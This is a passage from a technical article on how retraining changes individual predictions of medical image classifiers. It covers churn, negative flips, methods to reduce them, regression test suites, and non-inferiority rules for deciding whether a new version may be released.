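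Fixing the initial weights reduced churn in this study, but Summers and Dinneen found that every source of randomness had about the same effect. Jordan (2023) repeated their one-bit experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and found that the result depends on how long training lasts, which may explain the difference.

The GPU's rounding also affects models trained on medical images. Eryılmaz, Koraş and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Randomness on Reproducibility in Computer Vision*, trained networks to distinguish benign from malignant findings on mammograms. They ran each combination of seed and training algorithm ten times, so that only the GPU's rounding varied. With the seed fixed, the AUC differed by up to 4.77%. On CIFAR-10, the largest difference in accuracy for any one seed was 1.81%, although AUC and accuracy are not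 directly comparable.

Deterministic training was neither consistently better nor consistently worse. In the slowest case on mammograms, it took 364 minutes instead of 304, which is 20% longer. (Eryılmaz and colleagues give 16% because they divide by the longer time.)

The effect of retraining also depends on the starting model. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) reports on four pretrained models fine-tuned on chest X-rays with three additional seeds. The standard deviation of the AUC was at most 0.001 for two of them but 0.014 for another. Three seeds give only a rough estimate, and a stable AUC doesn't show that individual results are stable.

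In *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023) retrained published algorithms for prostate cancer, pancreatic cancer and lung nodules seven to ten times each. Although every version was an ensemble of 5 or 20 networks, the AUC for diagnosing a patient differed between the best and worst runs by 2.3% for prostate cancer, 3.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.7% for lung nodules.

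Bosma and colleagues compared retrainings of the same algorithm using paired bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the test patients and checks how often one model beats the other. A difference looked significant, with a p-value below 0.05, in 26 of 174 comparisons (15%). About 5% would be expected by chance. A researcher who trained an old and a new method once each could easily mistake a lucky run for a better method. They estimate that the winner of a prostate cancer competition would have a 38% chance of winning again if every team retrained its algorithm.

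They propose training each method several times and comparing the two groups of results with a permutation test. In simulated comparisons where the methods did not differ, the test found a significant difference 4.7% of the time. But each method needs five to ten trained ensembles, and one of their ensembles for prostate or pancreatic cancer takes about 180 GPU hours to train. The test also compares training methods, whereas a team choosing between two finished models wants to compare the specific sets of weights it might release.

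### Does the variation matter if average accuracy is the same?

Jordan argues that most of the variation in accuracy comes from the limited size of test sets. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. He estimates that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary by only 0.03 points. When he split the test set in two, the networks that scored in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

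For a classifier with two classes, Jordan derives a simple approximation for the variance in accuracy on n test images:

variance ≈ error rate / (2n)

With an error rate of 10% and 300 test patients, the standard deviation of accuracy between retrained models is √(0.10/600), or 1.3 percentage points. Two retrained models could easily have accuracies of 89% and 91% on this test set even if neither is better for future patients.

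However, Jordan found that some retrained models really are better than others when test images differ systematically from the training images. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs but 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of object. This could explain the result of Bosma and colleagues, whose test patients for all three diagnostic tasks came from hospitals outside the training data. If all the retrained models had been equally good for those patients, bootstrapping should have found a difference in about 5% of comparisons, not 15%. The 15% is imprecise, however, because the 174 comparisons reuse the same few models.

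Even when retrained models are equally accurate on average, the result for one image can depend on the seed. One of Jordan's test images was classified correctly by 36% of the networks and another by 61%. If the second were a photograph of a woman with precancer, a network trained with a randomly chosen seed would have about a four in ten chance of missing it.

Jordan's formula itself implies substantial churn. Let εᵢ be the share of training runs that get image i wrong. With two classes, two runs disagree about that image with probability 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ). If errors on different images are independent, as Jordan found them to be approximately, the variance in accuracy is

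(1/n²) × Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ≈ error rate / (2n)

Multiplying both sides by 2n gives

(1/n) × Σ 2εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) ≈ error rate

The left side is the expected churn, so two retrained classifiers that each have a 10% error rate should disagree on roughly 10% of cases. Their accuracy is similar because about as many patients gain a correct result as lose one.

### Conflicting results on medical images

Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally good models give the same person different results. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured it on CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on each dataset, varying only the random initial weights of the last layer.

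The share of test images on which the 50 copies did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The ultrasound dataset had only 546 training and 156 test images. These percentages are higher than the churn between two copies would be, because each additional copy is another chance for disagreement. If each copy had a 1% chance of giving the less common of two answers, any two copies would disagree 2% of the time, but all 50 would agree only 61% of the time.

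Lockfisch and colleagues call the models equally valid because, for all but two, the confidence interval for accuracy overlapped with that of the best copy. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equality, particularly when the test set is small. Copies of one ultrasound model differed in accuracy by up to 16%. The researchers also used McNemar's test, which considers only cases where exactly one of two models is right. By this test, only 12% of the other copies of one network design for CT scans were indistinguishable from the best on the test set. A team can therefore use the test to rule out some models, but in every combination of dataset and design, there were several that a team could not distinguish from the best.

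More accurate models were usually more consistent. On retinal scans, a larger network raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all copies agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger network improved neither accuracy nor overall agreement, but the copies went from full agreement to disagreement, or the reverse, on 5.2% of the images.

As with repeat photographs, retraining is most likely to change the decision for patients near the decision threshold. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) reports that changed decisions cluster there and become less common with more training data. That study used clinical risk models, not image classifiers.

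Results for rare conditions can vary much more between training runs than an overall figure suggests. In *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, Shkolnikov (2026) trained a network on heart recordings with 20 different random seeds. The average AUC across 12 types of rhythm varied by 4.1 percentage points, but the AUC for one rare rhythm varied by 20.2 points. The test set had only 14 cases of that rhythm, so a few changed scores could move its AUC a lot.

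### Counting negative flips

Churn includes improvements as well as new mistakes. The negative flip rate counts only the new mistakes:

negative flip rate = (cases the released version gets right and the candidate version gets wrong) / (all cases)

A positive flip is a case that the released version gets wrong and the candidate version gets right. If both versions are 90% accurate on the same 1,000 cases, there are as many positive flips as negative flips, anywhere from 0 to 100 of each.

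| Errors of the two versions | Both right | Negative flips | Positive flips | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 900 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Churn of 10% | 850 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Independent | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 |
| No overlap | 800 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If two versions of a model are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, 9% of images (0.90 × 0.10) will be negative flips, meaning the old version classified them correctly and the new one does not. The rate is usually lower in practice because real models misclassify many of the same images. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two 152-layer networks that differed only in their initial weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, and they differed on 10.4% of the images, or about 5.2% negative flips. Independent errors would have produced 17%.

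A large gain in accuracy doesn't prevent negative flips either. Replacing AlexNet, an early convolutional network, with the much more accurate 152-layer network still produced a negative flip rate of about 3%.

In screening, an overall negative flip rate can hide missed cancers, just as an overall agreement rate can. Suppose that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the released version finds 50 of them. If the candidate misses five of those 50 but finds five of the ten that the released version missed, its sensitivity is unchanged, and the five new misses add only 0.05 percentage points to the negative flip rate. But the candidate misses a tenth of the cancers that the released version found, so a team should count flips separately for people with and without the disease.

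The team should also retrain the released version on its original data with several new seeds and count how many results flip. If a candidate trained with new images causes no more flips than these retrainings, the team has no reason to attribute its flips to the new images.

### Training a new version to make fewer new mistakes

Positive-congruent training aims to reduce errors and negative flips together. The method of Yan and colleagues, focal distillation, adds a penalty to the usual loss when the new model's output moves away from the old model's:

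total loss = cross-entropy + λ × Σ (α + β × cᵢ) × Dᵢ

For training image i, Dᵢ is the difference between the two models' outputs, and cᵢ is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if not. The extra weight β makes the new model's outputs match the old model's most closely on images the old model got right. Yan and colleagues tested this method on ImageNet, using the same network design and training images for both models. The positive flips below are calculated from the error rates and negative flips they reported.

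| How the new model was trained | Error rate | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| More weight on images the old model got right | 29.3% | 5.7% | 6.6% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Ensembles for both old and new models | 26.0% | 1.7% | 1.8% |

Focal distillation removed almost two thirds of the negative flips with almost no loss of accuracy, but it also removed two thirds of the positive ones, because the new model had largely learned to imitate the old one. This is harmless when the update offers nothing new, but a team that wants to correct the released version's mistakes should check that λ isn't large enough to preserve those mistakes. Simply giving more weight to images that the old model got right is unreliable. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised negative flips from 7.8% to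 11.1%.

Ensembles had the fewest negative flips and the lowest error rate, but the new ensemble had 187 million weights, compared with 12 million for a single network. The released version must also be an ensemble to get this result. Bosma and colleagues still found some variation between retrained ensembles.

Lockfisch and colleagues tested a stricter kind of ensemble, which gives a result only if all its members agree and otherwise refers the case to a doctor. This usually made results more accurate and more consistent, but it left some patients without an automatic result. If five independent models each have a 90% chance of calling an image positive, they all agree only 59% of the time. Requiring agreement also doesn't catch mistakes that all the models share.

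Weight interpolation avoids the cost of running several networks. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, start training the new model from the old model's weights and then blend the two sets:

w = α × w(old) + (1 − α) × w(new)

An α of 1 gives the old model and an α of 0 gives the new one. In the first section, retraining changed the toy classifier's logit from 200 × (x − 0.50) to 180 × (x − 0.53), and photograph B's score (x = 0.52) fell from 0.98 to 0.14. An equal blend of the two models has a logit of 190x − 97.7 and gives photograph B a score of 0.75, so it stays positive at a threshold of 0.5.

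A deep network is not linear, so blending two unrelated sets of weights may produce a useless model. Starting the new model's training from the old weights keeps the two sets closer together. In tests on text classifiers, blending reduced negative flips by up to a factor of three while keeping the new model's accuracy. Blending adds no computation at inference, and trying ten values of α requires no further training. A developer of image classifiers would have to confirm the benefit on images. The method can't combine two different network designs.

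*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for updates that add classes. It would apply, for example, to a cervical classifier that gains a separate class for invasive cancer. During training, the method adds a constant to the logits of the new classes, so the model must learn a wider margin in favor of the old classes. This margin remains when the developer removes the constant at inference. To limit the loss of accuracy on the new classes, the method also uses focal distillation from both the old model and a new one trained normally on all classes.

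Ricci and colleagues doubled the number of classes in two collections of everyday photographs. On CIFAR-100, negative flips among the old classes fell from 14.0% with ordinary training to 9.3%. On ImageNet, they fell from 9.2% to 6.0% or 6.1%, depending on how the method compared the models' outputs. The 6.1% version is the better choice because its overall error rate was 32.8%, close to the 32.9% of ordinary training, while the 6.0% version raised it to 34.1%. The method requires training an extra model and finding a suitable constant. If an update adds no classes, there is nothing to add the constant to, so only the distillation applies.

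Bhojanapalli and colleagues reduce churn by training several networks together, penalising differences between their outputs and rewarding confident predictions. Rewarding confidence could be a drawback for a diagnostic classifier, because scores close to 0 or 1 can change more between two photographs of the same patient.

Shkolnikov removes the randomness from training. He calculates the initial weights from a formula, uses a fixed image order and allows only deterministic GPU operations, so repeated training on the same hardware gives identical weights. He found no significant loss of performance from the calculated initial weights on seven benchmarks with small medical images. An auditor could use such a procedure to confirm that a given set of images and code produced the released model. The procedure doesn't make the model's answers more correct than those of another run, and adding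 one new patient to the training set could still change the results for many other patients.

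## Building a regression test suite for a new version

Retraining can change many patients' results while barely changing the average, so a team has to compare a candidate version with the released one case by case. A regression test suite consists of a fixed set of images, the released version's stored results and a list of checks. The suite should reveal unwanted changes rather than require every score to stay the same, since developers usually update a model to improve some scores.

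### Which changes should trigger the suite

New weights are an obvious reason to rerun the test suite, but scores can change even when the weights stay the same. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026), which covers programs built on language models, proposes rerunning a frozen suite automatically whenever anything on a written list changes. For an image classifier, the list could look like this.

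| What changes | Tests it needs |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every layer below except the exact score comparison |
| Decision threshold | Exact scores, then class changes, near-duplicate pairs and subgroups at the new threshold |
| Preprocessing code, including cropping and quality checks | Pixel arrays, then every layer if any pixel differs |
| Libraries and drivers | Pixel arrays and near-exact scores, then every layer if either test fails |
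| Computer or GPU type | Near-exact scores |
| Numerical precision | Case-by-case comparison with extra borderline cases, then the remaining layers |
| Camera, scanner or its software | New images from the changed equipment: repeat pairs, subgroup accuracy and score distribution |

Stored images can't show how new imaging equipment will affect a classifier, because they came from the old equipment and will get the same scores as before. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) found that a mammography program's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment. The program then needed a separate threshold for each version of the equipment's software. A clinic may treat such an upgrade as routine maintenance and never tell the classifier's developer. Image headers often record the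 device model and software version, so the classifier's software can alert staff when either is unfamiliar.

If an update changes both the weights and the preprocessing, the team should also run the old weights with the new preprocessing, and the new weights with the old preprocessing. These runs show which change caused a difference.

### The layers of the suite

The quickest tests run first, because a fault in decoding would make every later result hard to interpret. If the update doesn't change the weights or preprocessing, each stored image should receive the same score as before, within the tolerances of the determinism test described earlier.

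If the new version has new weights, its scores will differ, so the team compares predicted classes instead. It sorts the cases into those that both versions get right, those that both get wrong, those that only the old version gets right (negative flips) and those that only the new version gets right (positive flips), separately for patients with and without the disease. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that a test's summary result can stay the same after an update even though the model now fails under one setting and passes under another. The team should therefore keep both versions' scores for every case as well as the totals. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 may be only the usual effect of retraining, but a fall from 0.95 to 0.05 needs an explanation. Ricci and colleagues explain that new classes reduce the margins that protected the old ones, so updates that add a class need particular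 care.

Next, both versions score the same near-duplicate pairs, and the team compares how often each version classifies the two images in a pair differently. The pairs also help the team interpret flips. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a woman with precancer scores 0.55 and 0.40 on two photographs with the released version, but 0.45 and 0.52 with the candidate. The first photograph is a negative flip and the second a positive one, but her result was already unstable with the released version. If the released version instead puts both photographs above the threshold and the candidate puts both below it, the evidence of a regression is much stronger.

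The fourth layer tests altered images, which the next subsection describes. The fifth repeats the comparison within subgroups defined by device, site and patient characteristics. Manufacturer is too broad a category for devices. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Google's program recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model but 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. For patient characteristics, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that the AUC of Transpara 2.1 fell from 0.955 for the least dense breasts to 0.857 for the densest. A gap that exists in both versions is a weakness but not a regression, so the new version's result for each subgroup needs to be compared with the old version's result for the same subgroup.

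Sensitivity estimates from small subgroups are imprecise. In the Swiss study by Blum and colleagues, the GE device had imaged only 21 women with cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 70% to 99%. Even so, errors can be concentrated enough in one subgroup to need attention. Of the 16 screen-detected cancers that the program missed at the common threshold, 12 had been imaged on the Philips device, which had taken only a quarter of the mammograms.

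The sixth layer is a set of past failures. Every confirmed error from clinical use becomes a permanent test, including software errors unrelated to the network. On the hospital platform of Kadoury and colleagues, clinicians gave 140 negative ratings in 13 weeks. They cited a missed finding in 41 cases, and the wrong image series or wrong side of the body in 19. Clinicians looked at flagged and conflicting results more often than routine ones, so their ratings are a good source of test cases but a poor estimate of accuracy.

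The last layer compares score distributions at the working threshold. It needs recent, unselected images but no diagnoses. For each device, the team counts how many images each version scores above the threshold and how many it scores just above or just below it. In the trial deployment of Google's program, the AUC was 0.98, the same as in the earlier data, but the AUC does not depend on the threshold and so could not show that the threshold was wrong. The program initially recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services, where the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the threshold on images from 2016 and had to change it after about two weeks.

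### Altered images and metamorphic tests

A metamorphic test checks whether two related inputs give outputs that are related in the expected way. For example, dimming a photograph slightly should not change its predicted class. The test can use images without a confirmed diagnosis because it only compares the two outputs with each other.

When diagnoses are available, a team can also calculate the robustness score defined in *TestifAI* (2026), which is the share of images that a model classifies correctly after a given alteration. This score mixes two things, because a more accurate candidate starts with more correct images. Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, a tool for testing text classifiers, separate them by using only the examples that both versions classify correctly before the alteration:

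matched pass rate = (matched examples that pass after alteration) / (all matched examples)

In one of their tests, retraining raised accuracy from 46% to 73%, but the pass rate on 7,513 matched texts with extra spaces inserted by the tool fell from 69% to 45%. A team that checked only accuracy would have missed this drop. The same calculation works for image classifiers, but the result doesn't show how often they regress in this way, because extra spaces have no direct equivalent in images.

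The released version's pass rate is a more realistic standard than 100%, because a rule that allowed no failures would probably block every release. In *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, simple alterations such as rotation led to wrong classifications for 6.5% to 22% of skin lesions, depending on the test set.

The alterations must suit the type of image:

| Alteration | What it imitates | When the class should stay the same |
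|---|---|---|
| Slight blur or sharpening | Focus or image processing | If the lesion remains clearly visible |
| Small change in brightness | Lighting or exposure | Within the range seen in real repeat images |
| Small rectangle near the border | A label or marker | If it covers no relevant tissue |
| Scattered single-pixel dots | Dust or a faulty detector | If they do not resemble the disease, such as breast calcifications |
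| Rotation by 180 degrees | Camera held the other way up | For close-up skin photographs, but not chest X-rays |

Several of these come from *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems* (ur Rehman and Izurieta, 2025), which proposes seven alterations for chest X-rays. The method alters both the training and test images, retrains the network several times and compares the results statistically. It detected 86% of the faults that the researchers deliberately put into the programs. However, it tests the training code, not a finished set of weights. A network trained on upside-down X-rays should work on them, but there is no reason to expect a released classifier to do so.

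*Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) proposes five checks before a team adopts a metamorphic relation. The team should base the relation on a clinical guideline, ask clinicians to review it, confirm it in real patient data, keep the input alterations within realistic limits, and state exactly what change in the output it allows. Wu, E and Chen had not yet done the clinician review or the check against patient data.

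Their pilot also shows how a pass rate can mislead. They reversed the sign of every blood pressure value in both the training and test data, then retrained three models that predict heart disease. The AUC changed by at most 0.007, while the share of patients who failed the blood pressure test fell from 31–67% to zero. The share fell to zero because a plausibility filter rejected every negative blood pressure, leaving no patients to test. A logistic regression model trained on reversed values reverses the corresponding weight and makes the same predictions, so the AUC had no fault to detect, although Wu and colleagues present this as a fault that it missed. The useful warning was that the filter rejected every value, so a suite should report how many images each test covered and fail if that number drops unexpectedly.

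### Assembling the reference set

The test suite first needs a reliable diagnosis for each patient. A biopsy can confirm disease, but doctors rarely take one from someone who seems healthy, so negative cases need follow-up. The choice of follow-up can greatly change the measured accuracy. British researchers found that Google's mammography program had a sensitivity of 91% when they counted only cancers found at the screening itself, but 54% when they also counted those found during the next 39 months.

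A random sample may contain very few examples of a rare cancer, so the team has to seek out serious cases. The test set also needs borderline cases, such as those that experts disagree on or that the model scores close to the threshold. If the set includes only cases on which two radiologists agree, it will leave out many of the patients whose results are most likely to change.

No patient in the reference set may appear in the training data, even with a different image. The team has to check this again for every candidate, because new training data may include patients from the reference set. Such an overlap would bias the comparison in favour of the candidate, because only the candidate was trained on those patients. Matching patient identifiers catches most overlaps, and comparing the images can catch copies under a different identifier.

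Each edition of the set needs a version number and a hash for every image and label file. If an expert corrects a label, the team creates a new edition and reruns both model versions on it. With the results, the team should record the exact version of the classifier and of the imaging equipment's software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that several published studies did not report the classifier's version, and notes that an evaluation of Transpara 1.7.0 does not support claims about Transpara in general.

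Developers can use most of the test set freely while they work, but they should hold back one portion until a candidate has passed every other test. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) tested model updates on tabular data. Of the updates that looked better on the data used to choose them, 12.5% to 25.6% were no better on data held back from the start.

### Why hard cases cannot show clinical accuracy

A suite full of hard cases is good at finding faults, but the sensitivity and specificity measured on it don't apply to a clinic. Suppose 90% of a clinic's cancers are easy to see, and the classifier finds 95% of those but only 50% of the hard ones. Its sensitivity in the clinic is 0.90 × 95% + 0.10 × 50% = 90.5%. On a suite with equal numbers of easy and hard cancers, its sensitivity would be 72.5%.

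Adding patients with disease to the suite also raises the proportion of positive results that are correct. For a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, 89% of positive results are correct if half the patients in the suite have cancer. If 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, the same classifier produces 48 correct positives and 994 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its positive results are correct.

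If the team drew its easy and hard cases at random from known groups, it can weight the results to match the mix of cases in the clinic. This doesn't work for past failures, because the released version got all of them wrong by definition. Almost any different model will look better on them, including the released version retrained with a new seed. Past failures should therefore count only toward their own layer's score.

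Comparisons with doctors on an enriched set are also unreliable. *Monitoring AI Software Updates in Mammography* warns that a high share of cancers in a test set may lead human readers to recall more women than usual, but does not affect the software. Thresholds should come from ordinary patients too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* used such a threshold, although its test set contained extra cancers.

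### How Moscow tested a mammography program

Moscow's health authorities have used a standard procedure to test commercial imaging programs since 2020. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* (Vasilev, Rumyantsev and colleagues, 2025) describes how five versions of Celsus Mammography went through it. Two of the paper's authors work for the program's developer.

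The procedure started with a functional test on four examinations. A radiologist checked whether the program processed every view, marked findings clearly and reported its own version number, among other requirements. Version 0.14.0 lacked a required "research purposes only" label and marked findings in colours that were hard to distinguish on the monochrome monitors used for mammography. The developer corrected both faults, and the program passed a retest.

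The second stage, called calibration testing, measured accuracy on 100 examinations, half of them with suspicious findings. Despite its name, it did not check whether scores matched observed risks. To pass, a version needed an AUC of at least 0.81, the lower end of the confidence interval for radiologists, and no measure could be more than 10% below the developer's claim.

| Version | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Within the limits? |
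|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14.0 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.84 | No |
| 0.15.0 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.84 | Yes |
| 0.16.0 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 0.17.0 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.78 | Yes |
| 0.18.0 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.93 | Yes |

The first version failed on AUC and on sensitivity, which was 14% below the claimed 0.72. Over the next month, the developer added training images and changed the preprocessing and the network. Version 0.15.0 passed and moved on to monitoring in clinical use, where technical defects had to affect less than 10% of each month's examinations. The average defect rate fell from 9.0% at the start of the study to 1.0% at the end.

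The procedure kept a weak version out of the clinics, and setting the limits in advance made the result hard to dispute. But the test set was small. Sensitivity rose from 31 of 50 women to 34, so three more correct detections helped turn a failure into a pass. The set was also public, so a developer could have tuned a program to it. Its images came from three manufacturers' equipment, while the clinics used equipment from ten.

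The limits were also based on the developer's claims, not on the previous version's results. Between versions 0.16.0 and 0.17.0, the AUC rose but false alarms increased from 7 to 11 of 50 women, and the rules did not require anyone to review the new ones. The last row of the table also gives a sensitivity of 0.85, which is impossible with 50 women because 42 detections give 0.84 and 43 give 0.86. The final test may therefore not have used exactly the same set.

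When a code correction left the network design unchanged, the testers considered the accuracy test redundant and did not repeat it. Skipping it was risky because a different image decoder or resizing method can change the scores substantially. Rescoring the 100 stored examinations would have shown whether a correction had changed their scores.

### A worked release report

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team wants to replace version 4.1 of a cervical classifier with version 4.2, which has new weights and a new image library. Both versions use a threshold of 0.5. The reference set has one photograph of each of 1,200 women, 300 of whom have precancer. It also has separate photographs for the repeat and altered-image tests.

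| Check | Version 4.1 | Version 4.2 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores when rerun on the same files | Identical | Identical | Pass |
| Pixel arrays that match version 4.1 | – | 1,000 of 1,200 | Review |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.93 | Better |
| Precancers found | 247 of 300 | 255 of 300 | Better |
| Correct negatives | 764 of 900 | 782 of 900 | Better |
| Disagreement rate between two photographs | 12.0% | 11.5% | Similar |
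| Matched pass rate on altered images | 93% | 94% | Similar |
| Corrected past failures | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | Pass |

On accuracy alone, version 4.2 looks ready for release. The results by device, here for the women with precancer, show otherwise.

| Device | Women | Found by 4.1 | Negative flips | Positive flips | Found by 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 115 | 4 | 14 | 125 |
| B | 110 | 90 | 3 | 11 | 98 |
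| C | 50 | 42 | 11 | 1 | 32 |
| Total | 300 | 247 | 18 | 26 | 255 |

Sensitivity on device C fell from 84% to 64%. If the 18 negative flips had been spread evenly over the precancers that version 4.1 found, only about three would have been on device C. Correct negatives on this device rose from 126 to 135 of 150, so the classifier is calling fewer women positive whether or not they have precancer. This suggests its scores there have shifted downwards.

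The 200 photographs with different pixel arrays all came from device C. When the team runs the old weights with the new image library, nine of the 11 negative flips reappear. They reappear because the new library ignores a colour profile in device C's files, so the photographs reach the network too dark. Lowering the threshold for device C might restore the sensitivity, but it would not fix the fault. The team blocks the release, corrects the colour handling and reruns the whole suite, since the correction could affect other devices. The team keeps the sealed portion closed until the corrected version passes.

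### What blocks a release and who reviews the rest

The team should decide which failures block a release before it sees any results. Hossain and colleagues build this into their tool, which labels each type of failure as either blocking or a warning. For a diagnostic classifier, a reasonable division would be:

| Finding | Response | Who examines it |
|---|---|---|
| Different scores on identical reruns, missing results, or results for the wrong patient or side | Block | Software engineer |
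| Return of a corrected past failure | Block | Engineer and clinician |
| Accuracy below a preset limit, overall or in a subgroup | Block | Statistician and clinician |
| New miss of a rare but serious disease | Block until reviewed | Two specialist clinicians |
| Negative flips clustered by device or site | Block until explained | Engineer, statistician and clinician |
| Other negative flips | Review | Two specialist clinicians |
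| More class changes on altered images or repeat pairs | Review | Engineer and clinician |
| Shift in the score distribution | Review | Statistician and screening lead |

*One Verdict Is Not Enough* calls a newly failing test "a signal to inspect, not proof of fault", so a review is necessary. Some negative flips will turn out to be caused by wrong labels in the reference set. The clinicians should also examine positive flips, without knowing which version gave which result, because if they correct labels only where the candidate appears to be wrong, every correction will make the candidate look better.

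Someone outside the development team should make the final decision and record why they accepted each warning. If a blocking rule proves too strict, the team can change it for the next candidate but not for the one it has just tested. A version that passes can then run in silent mode, scoring new patients without showing clinicians the results. Kadoury and colleagues require this step before clinicians see any model's results. If a model later breaches a fairness limit for a patient group, it goes back into silent mode, and the hospital returns to the earlier version if the problem persists.

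## Deciding from test results whether a new version may be released

A regression test suite produces counts of gained and lost cases. Before seeing any results, the team should agree on a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance it will accept. It is safer to release the candidate version only if there is evidence that any loss is smaller than this margin than to release it whenever the tests find no statistically significant harm. Small tests rarely find significant harm even when it exists, so a harmful version could pass because too few cases were tested.

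### "No harm found" and "no worse than the margin"

Suppose a test set contains 60 cancers, and the candidate and the released version each find three that the other misses. The observed difference in sensitivity is zero, but with so few cancers the candidate's true sensitivity could easily be several percentage points lower.

Let g be the number of cancers gained (positive flips), l the number lost (negative flips) and n the number of patients with cancer, counting each patient once. The difference in sensitivity d and its standard error are

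d = (g − l) / n

SE = √(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

If d is roughly normally distributed, its one-sided 95% lower bound is d − 1.645 × SE. The candidate passes if this bound is above −m, where m is the margin. With three gained and three lost, d is 0, the standard error is √6/60, or 4.1 points, and the lower bound is −6.7 points, so the candidate fails a 5-point margin.

McNemar's test uses the same two counts to check whether the versions differ in sensitivity at all. If they are equally sensitive, each cancer on which they disagree is as likely to be a gain as a loss. The exact test calculates the probability that g + l fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as g and l did. For larger counts, the statistic (g − l)²/(g + l) gives a good approximation, and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level.

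| Cancers | Gained | Lost | Difference in points | Lower bound | McNemar p-value | 5-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −6.7 | 1.00 | Fail |
| 60 | 2 | 7 | −8.3 | −16.4 | 0.18 | Fail |
| 400 | 20 | 12 | +2.0 | −0.3 | 0.22 | Pass |
| 4,000 | 40 | 80 | −1.0 | −1.4 | below 0.001 | Pass |

In the second row, the candidate detects five fewer cancers out of 60, but the difference is not significant by McNemar's test. In the last row, the loss is highly significant but well within the margin. The team made the clinical judgement that such a loss is acceptable when it chose the margin. In a programme with 600 cancers a year, a margin of 5 points allows up to 30 additional missed cancers annually, which may be hard to defend unless the update brings some other benefit.

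Running both versions on the same patients makes the test much more precise. If the two versions in the third row had been tested on separate groups of 400 cancers, with sensitivities of 80% and 82%, the lower bound would be about −2.6 points instead of −0.3.

The normal approximation fails when there are very few flips. With no flips, the standard error and the lower bound are both 0, whether the test set has 10 cancers or 10,000. An exact calculation avoids this problem. If the true rate of negative flips is q, the chance of seeing none among n cancers is (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This value of q is 4.9% for 60 cancers but just over 5% for 58, so with 58 cancers a candidate would fail a 5-point margin even if it agreed with the released version on all of them.

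A team can estimate in advance how many cancers it needs. If the versions are truly equally sensitive and disagree on a share r of the cancers, the candidate has about an 80% chance of passing when

n ≈ 6.2 × r / m²

When a model's error rate is 10%, retraining alone produces a disagreement rate of roughly 10%. At that disagreement rate, a 5-point margin requires about 250 cancers and a 2-point margin about 1,550. If 60 in 10,000 screened women have cancer, collecting 250 cancers requires images from about 42,000 women.

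### Separate limits for sensitivity, specificity and subgroups

A single margin for overall accuracy is not enough, because a new version could miss more cancers and still pass by raising fewer false alarms. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) calls an update acceptable if it is non-inferior on every measure, each with its own margin, and better on at least one. Requiring an improvement blocks changes that bring no benefit, which drug and device manufacturers have sometimes used to keep prices high or make comparison harder for competitors. This requirement would also block a security fix that leaves accuracy unchanged, so a team may want to waive it for such updates.

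The margins for sensitivity and specificity should usually differ. If 60 of 10,000 screened women have cancer, a loss of 5 percentage points in sensitivity means three more missed cancers, while the same loss in specificity means about 500 more false alarms.

Subgroups need limits too. In the invented release report in the previous section, version 4.2 gained 26 precancers and lost 18 among 300 women. The lower bound for the difference in sensitivity is −1.0 point, which is within a 5-point margin. But on device C it gained one precancer and lost 11 among 50 women, so sensitivity fell by 20 points, with a lower bound of −30. Suppose the team corrects the colour fault and the new version then gains three precancers and loses three on device C. The lower bound is still −8.1 points, so the corrected version also fails, this time because too few women were tested on that device.

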